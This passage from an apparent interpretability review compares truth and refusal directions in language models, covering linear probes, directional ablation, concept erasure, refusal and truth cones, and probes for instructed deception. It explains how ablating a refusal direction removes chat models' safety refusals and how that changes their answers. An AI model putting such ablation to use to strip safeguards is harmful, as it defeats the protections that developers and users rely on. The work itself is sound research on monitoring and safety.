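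Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, argues that capturing instructed deception takes several dimensions. Kumar told Gemma 3 models to answer questions either honestly or falsely. Classifiers using only the first principal component of the activations had AUROCs of 0.61–0.80, while those using five components reached 0.91–0.99. Kumar considers this decisive evidence against a single direction.

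But an ordinary linear probe, which also uses only one direction, reached at least 0.998. If a label depends on the sum of five components, a classifier needs all five to compute it, but the sum still lies along a single direction. In Kumar's own permutation tests, no component was distinguishable from chance, even within one kind of deception.

Kumar's transfer tests are more relevant. In the largest model, a probe trained on instructed false answers scored 0.147 on replies that contradicted the model's own beliefs, and a probe trained on role-play scored 0.222. The prompts may explain some of this failure. In the instructed set, 29–41% of the answers labelled deceptive were correct, and in the two models Kumar checked, the probe flagged these as readily as the false ones. It had apparently learned to detect the instruction to deceive.

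### Counting directions by removing them

Some researchers count directions by training a probe, removing its direction from the activations, and training another on what remains, as Elazar and colleagues did with BERT. In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) used this method on arguments that models wrote for right and wrong answers. They found about 20 directions that predicted deception in a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model and nearly 100 in models with 7 and 14 billion parameters. They doubt that arguments written on request capture true deception.

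These counts probably greatly overestimate the number of dimensions. Suppose activations for true statements average (1, 1) and those for false statements average (−1, −1), so the two groups differ along a single line. If the first probe's direction is (1, 0), removing it leaves averages of (0, 1) and (0, −1), which a second probe can separate along (0, 1). The method then counts two perpendicular directions for a single difference. In a model with thousands of dimensions, this can happen many times.

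Ying and colleagues used a more informative version of the method. They removed five directions that worked on all their datasets, then several more that worked on groups of datasets. They could still find directions that worked well on one dataset and performed near chance on the others. Remnants of a general truth direction should have worked on the other datasets too, so these directions are better evidence that some truth directions are specific to one kind of statement. However, each might reflect a feature that happens to accompany truth in a single dataset.

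### Three claims about the second dimension

Good evidence supports the existence of a second truth dimension at some layers. Poulis and colleagues found it in a model closely related to the main one Bürger and colleagues studied, and Vicidomini found it in a small Qwen model using a polarity test. At layer 7 of Llama-3.1-8B, ignoring t_P would leave out most of the truth-related variance that the plane explains.

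The second dimension is much less likely to be polarity-sensitive in every case. Bürger and colleagues' main datasets varied topic, truth and polarity, so any strong interaction with truth that held across topics was likely to involve polarity. Experiments that vary something else, such as whether names are real or whether the prompt asks for lies, could produce a different second dimension.

A single direction has often been enough to separate true statements from false ones when the training data were varied, but even two dimensions don't capture everything that distinguishes them. About a third of the truth-related variance at layer 12 lies outside the original plane. Ying and colleagues' specialised directions suggest further dimensions, as do the additional directions in *From Directions to Cones* (2025) that steer models' truth judgements.

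## Do the two counts of dimensions measure the same thing?

The two counts measure different things. Refusal has a count of one because an experimenter has to change only one direction to control whether a model refuses. The count of two for truth is the number of directions needed to describe how true and false statements differ in a model's activations when some of the statements contain a negation. The same model could have a count of one by the first method and two by the second. When researchers tested truth in roughly the way they tested refusal, a single direction was enough to shift most of a model's answers.

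### Enough to control and enough to describe

Suppose each activation is a pair of numbers, its components along the general truth direction t_G and the polarity-sensitive truth direction t_P. The average activation is (1, 1) for true affirmative statements, (−1, −1) for false affirmative ones, (1, −1) for true negated ones and (−1, 1) for false negated ones. We need both numbers to describe the gap between true and false, because the gap is as wide along t_P as along t_G. Suppose also that the model answers "true" whenever the first number is positive. Adding (2, 0) to any false statement's activation then makes the model answer "true", so one direction is enough to control the answer.

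Conversely, stopping a behavior can require ablating more dimensions than a probe needs to detect the concept behind it. Suppose one layer writes a vector u for harmful requests, a later layer independently writes a vector v, and the model refuses if either is present. A probe between the two layers needs only u to detect harm, but stopping the refusals requires ablating both u and v.

New results affect the two counts differently. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* reports additional refusal directions, but one is still enough. For truth, each new kind of sentence can add a dimension along which true and false sentences differ, but can't remove one.

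The refusal count rises above one only when a single direction stops working. Something like this happened when Joad and colleagues ablated a safety direction on non-safety requests and a third or more of the refusals remained. So the count of one also depends on the range of inputs, and Arditi and colleagues tested ablation only on harmful requests.

### How an experiment's design limits the count

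Arditi and colleagues compared harmful and harmless instructions using difference-in-means, which subtracts one group's mean activation from the other's. This gives exactly one vector at each layer and token, no matter how complicated the model is.

With k groups, there are at most k − 1 independent differences between means. Bürger and colleagues crossed truth with polarity, which makes four groups and three contrasts. The table shows these contrasts beside those that a similar experiment on refusal would give.

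| Contrast | Truth and polarity | Harm and refusal |
|---|---|---|
| First factor | True minus false (t_G) | Harmful minus harmless |
| Second factor | Affirmative minus negated (p) | Refused minus answered |
| Interaction | How the gap between true and false changes with polarity (t_P) | How the gap between refused and answered changes with harm |

Two of the three contrasts in the middle column involve truth. Without negated statements, only one contrast would be left. Adding a third factor, such as whether the prompt tells the model to lie, would make eight groups and seven contrasts, four of them involving truth.

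These are upper limits, since an experiment can find that some contrasts are close to zero. Bürger and colleagues used six topics, which left room for more than two truth dimensions, so finding only two large ones is a result about the models. But if they had tested only affirmative statements, they would have reported a single truth direction, and their paper would have seemed to agree with the one on refusal.

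The same reasoning shows what the refusal direction r might contain. One can write an activation in the form that Bürger and colleagues used for truth:

a ≈ m + hH + sS + hsI

Here m is the overall mean, h is +1 for a harmful request and −1 for a harmless one, and s is +1 if the model refuses and −1 if it answers. The vectors H, S and I stand for harm, refusal and their interaction. In the 2024 experiment, the models refused nearly all the harmful requests and answered nearly all the harmless ones, so h and s were almost always equal. Subtracting the harmless mean from the harmful one then gives

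r ≈ 2H + 2S

The interaction cancels because hs is +1 in both groups. A truth experiment that uses only affirmative statements holds polarity constant, so its difference-in-means is 2t_G + 2t_P. Each experiment produces one vector, which can mix harm with refusal in the refusal experiment and truth with the truth-polarity interaction in the truth experiment.

Ablating the mixture doesn't reveal which signals it contains. Let H = (1, 0) and S = (0, 1), with m and I both zero. A harmful request that the model refuses has the activation (1, 1), and r points in the same direction. Ablating r removes both signals, leaving (0, 0). An experimenter would correctly conclude that one direction is enough, even though the model has separate signals for harm and refusal.

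Telling the signals apart requires harmful requests that the model answers, at (1, −1), and harmless requests that it refuses, at (−1, 1).

### Harm and refusal as separate factors

Such mixed cases are harder to collect than negated sentences, because a researcher can add "not" to any statement but can't simply choose whether a model refuses a request. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, came closest to a two-by-two test by gathering harmful requests that three chat models answered and harmless ones that they refused.

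They measured activations at the last token of the user's instruction and at the last token of the whole prompt, which comes after some chat-format tokens. At each position, they averaged the activations for refused harmful requests and, separately, for answered harmless ones. They then checked which average was closer to the mixed cases, meaning harmful requests the model answered and harmless ones it refused. At the end of the instruction, the mixed cases mostly grouped by whether the request was harmful. At the end of the prompt, they grouped by whether the model refused, though in Llama 2 this pattern appeared only in later layers.

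In Llama 2, the harmfulness direction from the end of the instruction and the refusal direction from the end of the prompt had an average cosine similarity of about 0.1. Adding either one could make a model refuse harmless requests. When each was added at its best layer in Llama 3 8B, the refusal rate reached 94% with the harmfulness direction and 100% with the refusal direction.

To separate the two effects, Zhao and colleagues asked the model whether a request could cause harm and told it to answer "Certainly" if so and "No" otherwise. Adding the harmfulness direction to harmless requests changed answers from "No" to "Certainly", but adding the refusal direction generally left them at "No". The harmfulness direction changed the model's judgement of the request, while the refusal direction seemed to act on the reply.

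Researchers studying refusal therefore also find at least two directions when they vary a second factor. However, the test isn't a complete two-by-two design, and the researchers did not estimate the interaction. The directions also come from different tokens, which might account for part of the low cosine similarity between them.

Joad and colleagues measured one direction from answered benign requests to refused benign ones, and another from answered benign requests to refused harmful ones. The cosine between the two is about 0.10, which supports the same conclusion. In the notation above, the first direction is 2S − 2I and the second is 2H + 2S. If S were the only signal, the two would be parallel, so either harm or the interaction must contribute substantially, unless some other difference between the sets of requests explains the low cosine.

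### One direction for truth

Marks and Tegmark tried to change a model's judgement of truth with a single direction. They gave LLaMA-2 models statements about the meanings of Spanish words, each followed by "This statement is:", and measured the probabilities of "TRUE" and "FALSE". At the end of each statement, they added a truth vector if the statement was false and subtracted it if the statement was true. A score of 0 meant no change, and a score of 1 meant that the model labelled false statements "TRUE" as confidently as it normally labels true ones, or the reverse.

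A difference-in-means vector from affirmative and negated statements about cities scored 0.85 in LLaMA-2-13B when it pushed false statements towards "TRUE" and 0.97 when it pushed true ones towards "FALSE". In LLaMA-2-70B, the scores were 0.81 and 0.95. By the standard used to count refusal as one-dimensional, truth also counts as one-dimensional here.

All the test statements were affirmative, so this doesn't show that one direction would still be enough with negated statements. For affirmative statements, the affirmative truth direction t_A should work about as well as t_G. A vector from only affirmative statements about cities did only slightly worse in LLaMA-2-13B, with scores of 0.77 and 0.90.

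The effect may not be specific to truth either. A vector built from Marks and Tegmark's nonfactual text with likely and unlikely endings scored 0.70 and 0.54 in the same model.

### Cones for truth

*From Directions to Cones* comes closest to a like-for-like comparison. It applied the refusal-cone method to truth in five Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2 chat models, all of which the refusal-cone study had also used.

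The researchers gave each model short statements about city locations, chemical symbols and animal classes, and told it to answer "Yes" or "No". They trained vectors to meet three conditions. Adding a vector to the activations for a false statement had to produce "Yes". Ablating it from the activations for a true statement had to produce "No". Ablating it also had to leave the model's replies to ordinary instructions almost unchanged.

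The cone search took place fairly deep in the network. When the researchers trained single vectors at every layer, the most effective ones came from 60–75% of the way through. In Llama-3.1-8B, that would be layers 19 to 24, after the point where Poulis and colleagues found that t_G overtakes t_P. If the Qwen and Gemma models develop similarly, the second truth dimension was already fading at the depth of the cone search. There is little reason to expect the cone's dimensions to match t_G and t_P.

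To test each cone, the researchers drew 64 random directions from it and ablated them one at a time. The next table gives the average answer switching rate, here the share of truthful answers that became untruthful. The last column gives the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much ablation changed the models' replies to 200 unrelated prompts. It is zero if ablation leaves the probabilities of the next tokens unchanged, and about 0.03 if a 50–50 choice between two words becomes 62–38.

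| Model | 1 dimension | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Divergence on unrelated prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 14B | 100% | 100% | 98.6% | 91.2% | 100% | 0.038 |
| Qwen 7B | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0.026 |
| Qwen 3B | 98.6% | 45.1% | 67.2% | 78.9% | 65.3% | Not reported |
| Gemma 9B | 100% | 100% | 100% | 98.6% | 97.3% | 0.031 |
| Gemma 2B | 100% | 100% | 53.7% | 43.1% | 27.1% | 0.045 |

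One direction is enough to switch nearly every answer in all five models. In Qwen 7B and Gemma 9B, the share of answers switched stays at 97% or more up to five dimensions, the most the researchers tested in Qwen 7B. In Gemma 2B, it falls to 27.1%. Refusal cones also weakened faster in smaller models, so truth and refusal look much alike under this method. A single direction controls each, and larger models have whole regions of directions that work.

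The rates depend on how well the search worked as well as on the model's geometry. A five-dimensional cone contains four-dimensional ones, so if a five-dimensional cone in Qwen 14B scores 100%, some four-dimensional cone must score about as well, but the one the search found scored 91.2%. In Qwen 3B, a four-dimensional cone scored 78.9%, yet the best two-dimensional cone found scored only 45.1%. The smaller models' low rates therefore don't prove that they lack larger cones.

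The divergence figures are low, but training had pushed them down, and the researchers discarded any cone with a basis vector whose divergence was above 0.1. The paper also doesn't give the cone size for these figures.

In the paper's favour, the method doesn't produce a cone for every label. The researchers found no meaningful cone for the sentiment of film reviews. They also tried toxicity, but couldn't find a working single direction from which to generate training targets.

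### Truth, or just saying yes?

In the training data, the right answer is "Yes" for every true statement and "No" for every false one. A vector that controlled only whether the model says yes could therefore meet the training conditions, because adding it would produce "Yes" and ablating it would produce "No". This objection is an inference from the paper's design, not an experimental result, but the design cannot rule it out. Harm and refusal coincided in a similar way in the 2024 refusal experiment.

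The answer switching rate has the same weakness, because the researchers ablated directions only on true statements. A model that answered "No" to everything after ablation would score 100%, even though it would still judge every false statement correctly.

The paper reports that other answer words, such as "true" and "false", gave similar results. When replies were unrestricted, the models sometimes answered in other languages, with words such as "Sí" or "Nein". The vectors therefore don't just control one English word. But "true" and "Sí" are both ways of agreeing, so a general direction for agreement would explain these results too. The low divergence on unrelated prompts doesn't rule out this explanation, since the researchers chose tasks such as summarising and rewriting, which rarely call for a yes or a no.

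The question that Zhao and colleagues used suggests a better test. If a model is asked "Is this statement false?" about "Paris is in Japan", the right answer is "Yes". Adding a vector that makes the statement seem true should change the answer to "No", while adding a vector that makes the model agree should leave it at "Yes". Negated statements alone wouldn't separate the two vectors, because "Paris is not in Japan" is true and the right answer to "Is this statement correct?" is still "Yes".

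Marks and Tegmark's experiment is less open to this objection, even though its labels also coincided with truth. They computed their directions from statements with no question attached, and added them before the words that ask for a label. A direction found this way is less likely to represent the answer the model is about to give than one trained directly to produce "Yes".

The truth cones need negated statements for a different reason. For affirmative statements, both t_G and t_P point from false to true, so a search that uses only these statements could accept either as a basis vector. Suppose t_G and t_P are perpendicular and have length 1. The direction 0.6t_G + 0.8t_P lies in the cone between them. Its dot product with t_A = t_G + t_P is 0.6 + 0.8 = 1.4, so adding it moves affirmative statements strongly towards "true". Its dot product with the negated truth direction, t_N = t_G −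 t_P, is 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2, so adding it moves negated statements slightly towards "false". A cone trained only on affirmative statements could therefore have a dimension that it would lose if the data included negations.

### The near-zero cosines

*From Directions to Cones* also compares its basis vectors with the difference-in-means direction for truth. In Gemma 9B, the first basis vector of each cone has a cosine similarity of 0.12–0.23 with that direction. The other basis vectors have cosine similarities of at most 8.4 × 10⁻⁹ in magnitude. The paper says this confirms that the difference-in-means direction captures only one facet of truth and that the remaining vectors encode additional structure.

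Those cosines are far too small to be a finding about the model. Two random vectors with d components typically have a cosine of about 1/√d. Poulis and colleagues list 3,584 components for Gemma 9B's activations, which gives about 0.017. The largest of the near-zero cosines is about two million times smaller. Training is also unlikely to produce such values, because none of the three training conditions includes the difference-in-means direction.

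Judging from the paper's tables, the procedure most likely made these vectors perpendicular to the difference-in-means, leaving only rounding error. Making the basis vectors perpendicular to one another would guarantee a zero cosine with the difference-in-means only if the first basis vector pointed exactly along it, but that vector's cosine with it is only 0.12–0.23. In the refusal study, the cone search began from random vectors and made them perpendicular only to each other, while a separate experiment looked for a refusal direction perpendicular to the difference-in-means. The truth study may have combined the two procedures without this being reported.

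A reporting error is also possible. The paper's appendix shows the same pattern for "Qwen-2.5-9B", which is not one of the models it lists.

If the procedure imposed the zero cosines, they are not evidence of extra structure. The answer-switching rates would still show that some directions perpendicular to the difference-in-means direction can change answers. But perpendicular refusal directions weakened each other in later layers, and perpendicular truth directions could do the same. The truth study did not check for this, so its five dimensions could all work through one mechanism.

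### Refusal and truth, test by test

The next table compares refusal and truth under the same kinds of test. "Untested" means that none of the studies in the table covers that combination of concept and test.

| Test | Refusal | Truth |
|---|---|---|
| Two-group contrast | Arditi and colleagues obtained one vector at each layer and token, the most that two groups can give. | Bürger and colleagues found one main component using affirmative statements alone. |
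| Factorial readout | Zhao and colleagues found different directions for harm and refusal at different tokens. Untested: all three contrasts at the same token. | Bürger and colleagues found two truth directions, in addition to polarity. |
| Single-direction intervention | Arditi and colleagues controlled refusal with one direction in 13 chat models. | Marks and Tegmark shifted most judgements of affirmative statements with one direction. Untested: negated statements. |
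| Cone search | *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* found cones of up to five dimensions. | *From Directions to Cones* found five-dimensional cones in larger models, using affirmative statements. Untested: negated statements, and questions to which "No" is the right answer for a true statement. |

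## What does removing a direction do to refusal and to truth?

Ablating one direction stopped most refusals in the 2024 chat models. Ablating one truth direction may leave most of the difference between true and false statements, because representing that difference takes at least two dimensions when some of the statements are negated. These claims are compatible because a model can stop acting on a distinction that its activations still encode.

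Suppose the average activation is (2, 1) for harmful requests and (−2, −1) for harmless ones, and the model refuses whenever the first number is above 1. Ablating the first axis sets the first number to 0, so the averages become (0, 1) and (0, −1). The model no longer refuses anything, but a probe can still separate the two groups by the second number.

Something similar probably happens in real chat models. In Llama 2, Zhao and colleagues' harmfulness and refusal directions had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.1. At that cosine, ablating one direction leaves the other with 99.5% of its length, if we ignore any effect the ablation has on later layers.

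### From one direction to a subspace

To ablate several directions at once, an experimenter first finds perpendicular unit vectors that span them and makes these the columns of a matrix V. The formula is then

x' = x − VVᵀx

Here Vᵀx is the list of components of x along the columns of V, and multiplying that list by V gives the vector to subtract. With a single column, this is directional ablation. If the columns are (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), the activation (2, 1, 5) becomes (0, 0, 5).

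The formula removes exactly the intended subspace only if the columns are perpendicular. The affirmative and negated truth directions, t_A and t_N, span the truth plane but usually aren't perpendicular. Ablating t_A and then t_N doesn't remove the whole plane, because the second step puts back some of the component along t_A that the first step removed. Replacing t_N with its component perpendicular to t_A, scaled to length 1, fixes this.

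### What each ablation leaves behind

The earlier example with t_G = (1, 0) and t_P = (0, 1.2) shows how much the effect of an ablation depends on which truth direction the experimenter removes. True statements averaged (1, 1.2) when affirmative and (1, −1.2) when negated, while false statements averaged (−1, −1.2) when affirmative and (−1, 1.2) when negated. The table gives the distance between the true and false means after each ablation.

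| Ablated | Gap among affirmative statements | Gap among negated statements | What a linear probe can still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3.12 | 3.12 | Separate both kinds along t_G |
| t_A | 0 | 3.07 | Separate negated statements only |
| t_G | 2.40 | 2.40 | Separate either kind alone, but in opposite directions |
| t_P | 2.00 | 2.00 | Separate both kinds along t_G |
| t_G and t_P | 0 | 0 | Nothing |

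Ablating t_A would make true and false affirmative statements indistinguishable, but the gap between true and false negated statements would keep 98% of its original size. The cosine between t_A and t_N is −0.44/2.44, or about −0.18, and √(1 − 0.18²) ≈ 0.98. Someone who worked only with affirmative statements might therefore wrongly conclude that they had erased truth from the model.

Ablating t_G moves true affirmative and false negated statements to (0, 1.2), and false affirmative and true negated ones to (0, −1.2). Each point now holds one true class and one false class, so the activation alone can't be used to tell whether a statement is true. It still shows whether the claim would be true without the "not", so a reader who knows whether the sentence contains a "not" can work out whether the statement is true. He, Li and colleagues (2026) use the same structure in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*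 to warn about erasure in general. A representation that records only whether two independent yes/no labels agree is statistically independent of each label, but anyone who knows one label can use it to work out the other.

The later layers of a language model could restore t_G after it is removed. The polarity direction p remains in the activations, and the MLPs are nonlinear, so they could combine p with t_P to write t_G back. The model may do this in its normal processing, since Poulis and colleagues found that t_P dominates at layer 7 of Llama-3.1-8B and t_G only takes over later. Their variance shares give a rough idea of how much would be left after ablating t_G. If t_G and t_P are perpendicular, about 89% of the gap between true and false statements within each polarity would remain at layer 7, and about 71% at layer 12.

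Arditi and colleagues dealt with the rewriting problem by ablating r at every layer. The same approach may work less well for truth. Poulis and colleagues compared probes for simple facts across all pairs of layers. The early probes pointed in different directions and the late ones were more alike, with a sharp change in the middle of the network. Ablating a t_G measured at layer 12 might therefore miss some of what the model writes at layer 20.

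### When can no linear probe read a label?

Linear concept erasure aims to change activations so that no linear classifier can predict a given label better than a constant guess. Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) proved in *LEACE* that this happens if and only if every class has the same mean activation.

One half of the proof starts from the fact that a linear classifier's average score over a class equals its score for the class mean. For convex losses, such as the one logistic regression minimises, the average loss over a class is at least the loss at that average score. A classifier therefore can't do better on the real activations than it would if every activation were replaced by its class mean. If all the class means are equal, it can't do better than a classifier that gives every activation the same score.

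An ablation therefore succeeds when it removes every difference between the class means. This takes one dimension for two classes and at most k − 1 for k classes. Belrose and colleagues erased 18 part-of-speech tags from BERT's activations by removing 17 dimensions at one layer. Elazar and colleagues' older method of repeated probing and removal took out 360 dimensions, and probes still did slightly better than guessing.

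The two methods also gave different results for where BERT uses parts of speech. The older method damaged word prediction most at layer 6. The smaller erasure had only a mild effect until layer 8 and its greatest effect at layer 11. Some of the older method's damage at layer 6 probably came from the hundreds of other dimensions it removed along with the part-of-speech information.

### One dimension for truth, or two?

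When a dataset has equal numbers of affirmative and negated statements, the mean activations for true and false statements differ only along t_G. Ablating t_G removes only one dimension and makes the two means equal. By the equal-means condition, a linear probe then can't read the truth label across the whole dataset.

Making truth unreadable within each polarity is a stricter goal. The true and false means must coincide among affirmative statements, which requires removing t_A, and among negated ones, which requires removing t_N. Removing both takes two dimensions unless t_G and t_P are parallel or one of them is zero. In layers where t_P is nearly zero, t_A and t_N nearly coincide, so removing one dimension would eliminate most of the difference between the means.

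The effect of ablation also depends on the proportion of affirmative and negated statements. If three quarters are affirmative, the difference between the overall means of true and false statements is proportional to t_G + 0.5t_P, or (1, 0.6) in the example. Ablating this direction leaves 33% of the gap between true and false among affirmative statements and 99% among negated ones. A linear probe for the whole dataset fails only because the remaining gaps point in opposite directions and cancel on average, since the smaller gap applies to three times as many statements.

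He et al. proved a general version of this for image embeddings, the lists of numbers that vision models compute from pictures. LEACE removes at most one dimension for a yes/no label. If a second label splits the data into two groups, and the differences between the average "yes" and "no" embeddings in each group are nonzero and not parallel, LEACE leaves the first label linearly readable in at least one group. This holds even when the two labels are independent, as truth and polarity are in a balanced dataset. The method He et al. propose removes the difference within each group, which takes up to two dimensions.

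They also tested LEACE on 85 pairs of attributes in celebrity photographs. In all four vision models, the erased attribute was still detectable among pictures that shared the other attribute. The same algebra applies directly to truth, although these experiments did not test it.

### What the condition means for ablating refusal

The refusal direction r is the difference between the mean activations for harmful and harmless instructions. Ablating r from unmodified activations at the layer and token where Arditi and colleagues measured it would make the two means equal, so no linear probe fitted to those instructions could tell the two groups apart there. At other layers and tokens, the difference between the means may not be parallel to r, so some of it can remain after ablation.

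Ablating r throughout the network complicates even the first case, because removing it from early layers changes what later layers compute. Belrose and colleagues warn that erasers fitted to the unmodified model can fail to erase a concept when applied at every layer. They instead fit the erasers one layer at a time, using activations already altered by the earlier erasers. When they removed part-of-speech information from LLaMA 7B in this way, its loss in predicting text rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte. Removing random subspaces of the same size had no visible effect.

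An earlier erasure method raised the loss to 3.24 on the same task, so a large effect doesn't always mean that a model relied heavily on the erased concept. For a yes/no label, both LEACE and ordinary ablation subtract a multiple of the mean difference, δ, and they differ in how much they subtract. With activations centred so that their mean is zero, the multiples are

ablation: δᵀx / δᵀδ

LEACE: δᵀΣ⁻¹x / δᵀΣ⁻¹δ

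where Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations. LEACE makes the smallest average squared change that equalises the means. Suppose δ = (1, 0), both components have a variance of 1, and their covariance is 0.5. Ablation changes (1, 2) to (0, 2). LEACE subtracts x₁ − 0.5x₂ from the first component, which is zero for this activation, so (1, 2) stays as it is. A first component of 1 is what one would expect from a second component of 2, so LEACE doesn't treat it as evidence about the label.

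Giving two classes the same mean hides their labels only from linear classifiers. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) gives a two-dimensional example with two groups of two points each, which a curved boundary can still separate after LEACE. Equal means also don't guarantee an AUROC of 0.5 for every score, as He and colleagues point out. If three true statements score 1, 1 and −2 and all the false ones score 0, both means are 0, but a true statement outscores a false one in two thirds of the pairs.

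### What remained after the truth plane was gone

Bürger and colleagues projected the plane of t_G and t_P out of stored activations from LLaMA3-8B, then fitted a new truth direction to what was left. The new direction still separated true from false statements about cities, including statements held out of training, whereas in the numerical example the removal would leave no such direction to find.

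But this direction was specific to its topic. Even when they trained it on both affirmative and negated statements about cities, it failed on other topics. Bürger and colleagues infer that each dataset has its own feature, f_i, which accompanies truth on one topic and not on others. One can add it to their equation:

a ≈ μ_i + τt_G + τp_i t_P + τf_i

They don't identify these features. For cities, one might be whether the city's name sounds like the country's language, which would help with "Paris is in France" but not with a statement about zinc's chemical symbol.

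A truth direction fitted only to cities would also include all of the feature specific to that topic, which is why the training data balances the topics. If six topics have perpendicular features of equal length, the average of those features is only about 41% as long as each one (1/√6), so a direction fitted to all six topics is much closer to the truth direction they share.

Bürger and colleagues also found that when they added conjunctions about cities to the training data, the new direction worked again on conjunctions and disjunctions about other topics. This result is harder to explain by topic. Something that compound sentences share across topics must therefore lie outside the plane.

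AUROC measures how well two groups separate, not how far apart they are, so it doesn't show how much truth-related structure lies outside the plane. A gap of 0.01 between the groups gives an AUROC close to 1 if the activations within each group vary by only 0.001 along that direction. Since no clear third principal component appeared, Bürger and colleagues conclude that the additional structure is minor. That seems right as a description of the variance, but a model could still use a small signal, so projecting out the plane doesn't guarantee that the model has lost access to information about truth.

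### Would removing the plane change a model's answers?

Bürger and colleagues removed the plane only from stored activations, so they didn't test how the model answers questions without it. No published experiment seems to ablate the span of t_G and t_P while a model runs and measure its answers. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025), a later study of how well truth probes generalise, also leaves open whether models use what the probes detect.

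The closest experiments removed or changed something else. The ablations in *From Directions to Cones* switched nearly all "Yes" answers to "No" in the larger models, but used vectors trained only on affirmative statements. Ying and colleagues intervened in Llama-8B along both the general truth direction and directions specific to one kind of statement. At the same strength setting, most of the specific directions shifted the model towards correct answers, while the general one shifted it slightly away from them, by 0.07 on average. They suggest that a general direction may be enough for monitoring a model, but that changing its behaviour reliably takes specific ones. If so, removing the direction that best detects truth may not have the largest effect on the model's behaviour.

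*Polarity Composition Hypothesis* (2026) offers a better design for testing whether a model needs a subspace. It studies how models judge whether a claim follows from an assumption when either may be negated, and learns separate subspaces for the polarity of each sentence and for how the two polarities combine. The experimenters test whether a model depends on one of these subspaces by replacing its coordinates with those from randomly chosen other examples, then compare the effect with the same replacement in a random subspace of equal size. This keeps each coordinate within its normal range, whereas setting it to zero may produce a value the model never normally encounters.

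The same procedure could be applied to the truth plane, and we can use the numerical example to predict the results. Suppose the model uses the component along t_G to answer "true" or "false". Ablating t_G would reduce its answers to chance on both affirmative and negated statements, while ablating t_P would not change its answers. Ablating t_A would reduce answers to chance only on affirmative statements. It would move a true negated statement from (1, −1.2) to about (1.18, −0.98), which is slightly further towards "true" along t_G.

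If the model instead works out each answer from t_P and polarity, ablating t_P would lower accuracy. The experiment would have to include negated statements, because t_G and t_P carry the same information when all the statements are affirmative, and a drop in accuracy after removing either would be hard to interpret. It would also have to cover several layers, since the model might use t_P in earlier layers and t_G in later ones.

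Reading a direction's meaning from the model's weights wouldn't settle the question either. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) labels directions by the words they promote, such as "truth" or "wrong", before any intervention. It treats a direction's effect on the model's verdict as a separate question. The direction may support the verdict, oppose it or have no effect.

### Why do scores on TruthfulQA fall?

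The one measured effect of refusal ablation on something like truth is on TruthfulQA, a test about common misconceptions. Arditi and colleagues found that ablating r lowered scores in all 13 of their models. In the largest model of each family, the score fell by between 1.0 points (Llama-2 70B, from 52.8 to 51.8) and 3.5 points (Yi 34B, from 55.4 to 51.9). Smaller models lost more, up to 5.9 points in Yi 6B. If ablation were equally likely to raise or lower each score, and the models were independent, all 13 scores would fall about once in 8,000 attempts.

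Arditi and colleagues think the reason is that TruthfulQA's subjects are close to topics that models refuse to discuss. Its categories include misinformation, stereotypes and conspiracies. One question is why the government lies about the truth that UFOs are alien ships. The unmodified Llama-3 8B rejected the premise. With r ablated, the model's response included a disclaimer that there was no definitive proof, followed by reasons why governments might hide the truth. The ablated model accepted more of the question's premise, which is a different failure from lacking the correct information.

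Yang and colleagues (2023) used further training to remove safety training, and TruthfulQA scores fell there as well. They didn't ablate a direction, which suggests that losing the habit of refusing is enough to lower the score. The evidence isn't decisive, because the further training may have weakened r too.

*The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* compares two ways of removing refusal. It reports TruthfulQA scores with no intervention, after ablating the difference-in-means direction, and after ablating the vector found by gradient search.

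| Model | No intervention | Difference-in-means ablated | Optimised vector ablated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 55.8 | 47.8 | 51.4 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 61.1 | 52.8 | 56.7 |
| Llama 3 8B | 52.8 | 48.7 | 51.0 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 46.5 | 42.9 | 44.0 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 57.2 | 54.2 | 54.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 63.1 | 58.7 | 60.0 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 70.8 | 63.3 | 67.9 |

Ablating the optimised vector lowered scores less in every model, by 1.8–4.4 points compared with 3.0–8.3 for the difference-in-means. When Wollschläger and colleagues ablated the difference-in-means, the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model lost more points than the three smaller ones, so larger models did not do better.

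This comparison complicates Arditi and colleagues' explanation. The two vectors removed refusals about equally well, so if lost refusals explained the whole fall in scores, the scores should have fallen by similar amounts. Part of the fall must come from something else in the difference-in-means direction. The gradient search penalised changes to the model's behaviour on harmless prompts, which would have made its vector less likely to include this other component. The component might be a general habit of caution, or of questioning premises, that harmful requests bring out along with refusal.

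Refusal and truth could in principle share a direction, but a lower TruthfulQA score doesn't show that they do. If r were a main truth direction, removing it should also hurt performance on tests that ask for plain facts, but scores on MMLU and ARC barely changed in the 2024 experiment. Arditi and colleagues also report that Llama-3 70B with r ablated, when asked for irrefutable evidence that the Earth is flat, replied that there was none and explained how we know that it is round.

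A weak overlap would be hard to detect this way. If r and t_G had a cosine similarity of 0.3, ablating r would still leave t_G with 95% of its length. Truthfulness could also fall without any overlap, because ablating one direction can change activations along a perpendicular one in later layers. Representational independence was meant to address this problem. Testing for a shared direction would require measuring the angle between r and t_G at each layer, then ablating r and checking whether true and false statements about neutral subjects, such as cities and chemical symbols, still separate along t_G.

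## What does adding a direction do to refusal and to truth?

Adding the refusal direction r moves the average harmless activation onto the average harmful one. The same vector works for every harmless prompt, since each activation ends up as far from the harmful mean as it started from the harmless mean. In experiments, adding r made models refuse harmless requests, and adding directions from most categories of refusal increased refusals of both harmful and benign requests.

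No single vector does the same for truth when some of the statements are negated. Adding 2t_A moves the average false affirmative statement onto the average true one, but for negated statements the required vector is 2t_N. The two vectors are equal only when t_P is zero.

### Where each truth vector leads

The running example has t_G = (1, 0) and t_P = (0, 1.2), with each activation measured from its dataset's mean. The table shows where adding each of three vectors moves the average false statement.

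| Vector added | False affirmative, from (−1, −1.2) | False negated, from (−1, 1.2) |
|---|---|---|
| 2t_A = (2, 2.4) | (1, 1.2), the true affirmative mean | (1, 3.6) |
| 2t_N = (2, −2.4) | (1, −3.6) | (1, −1.2), the true negated mean |
| 2t_G = (2, 0) | (1, −1.2) | (1, 1.2) |

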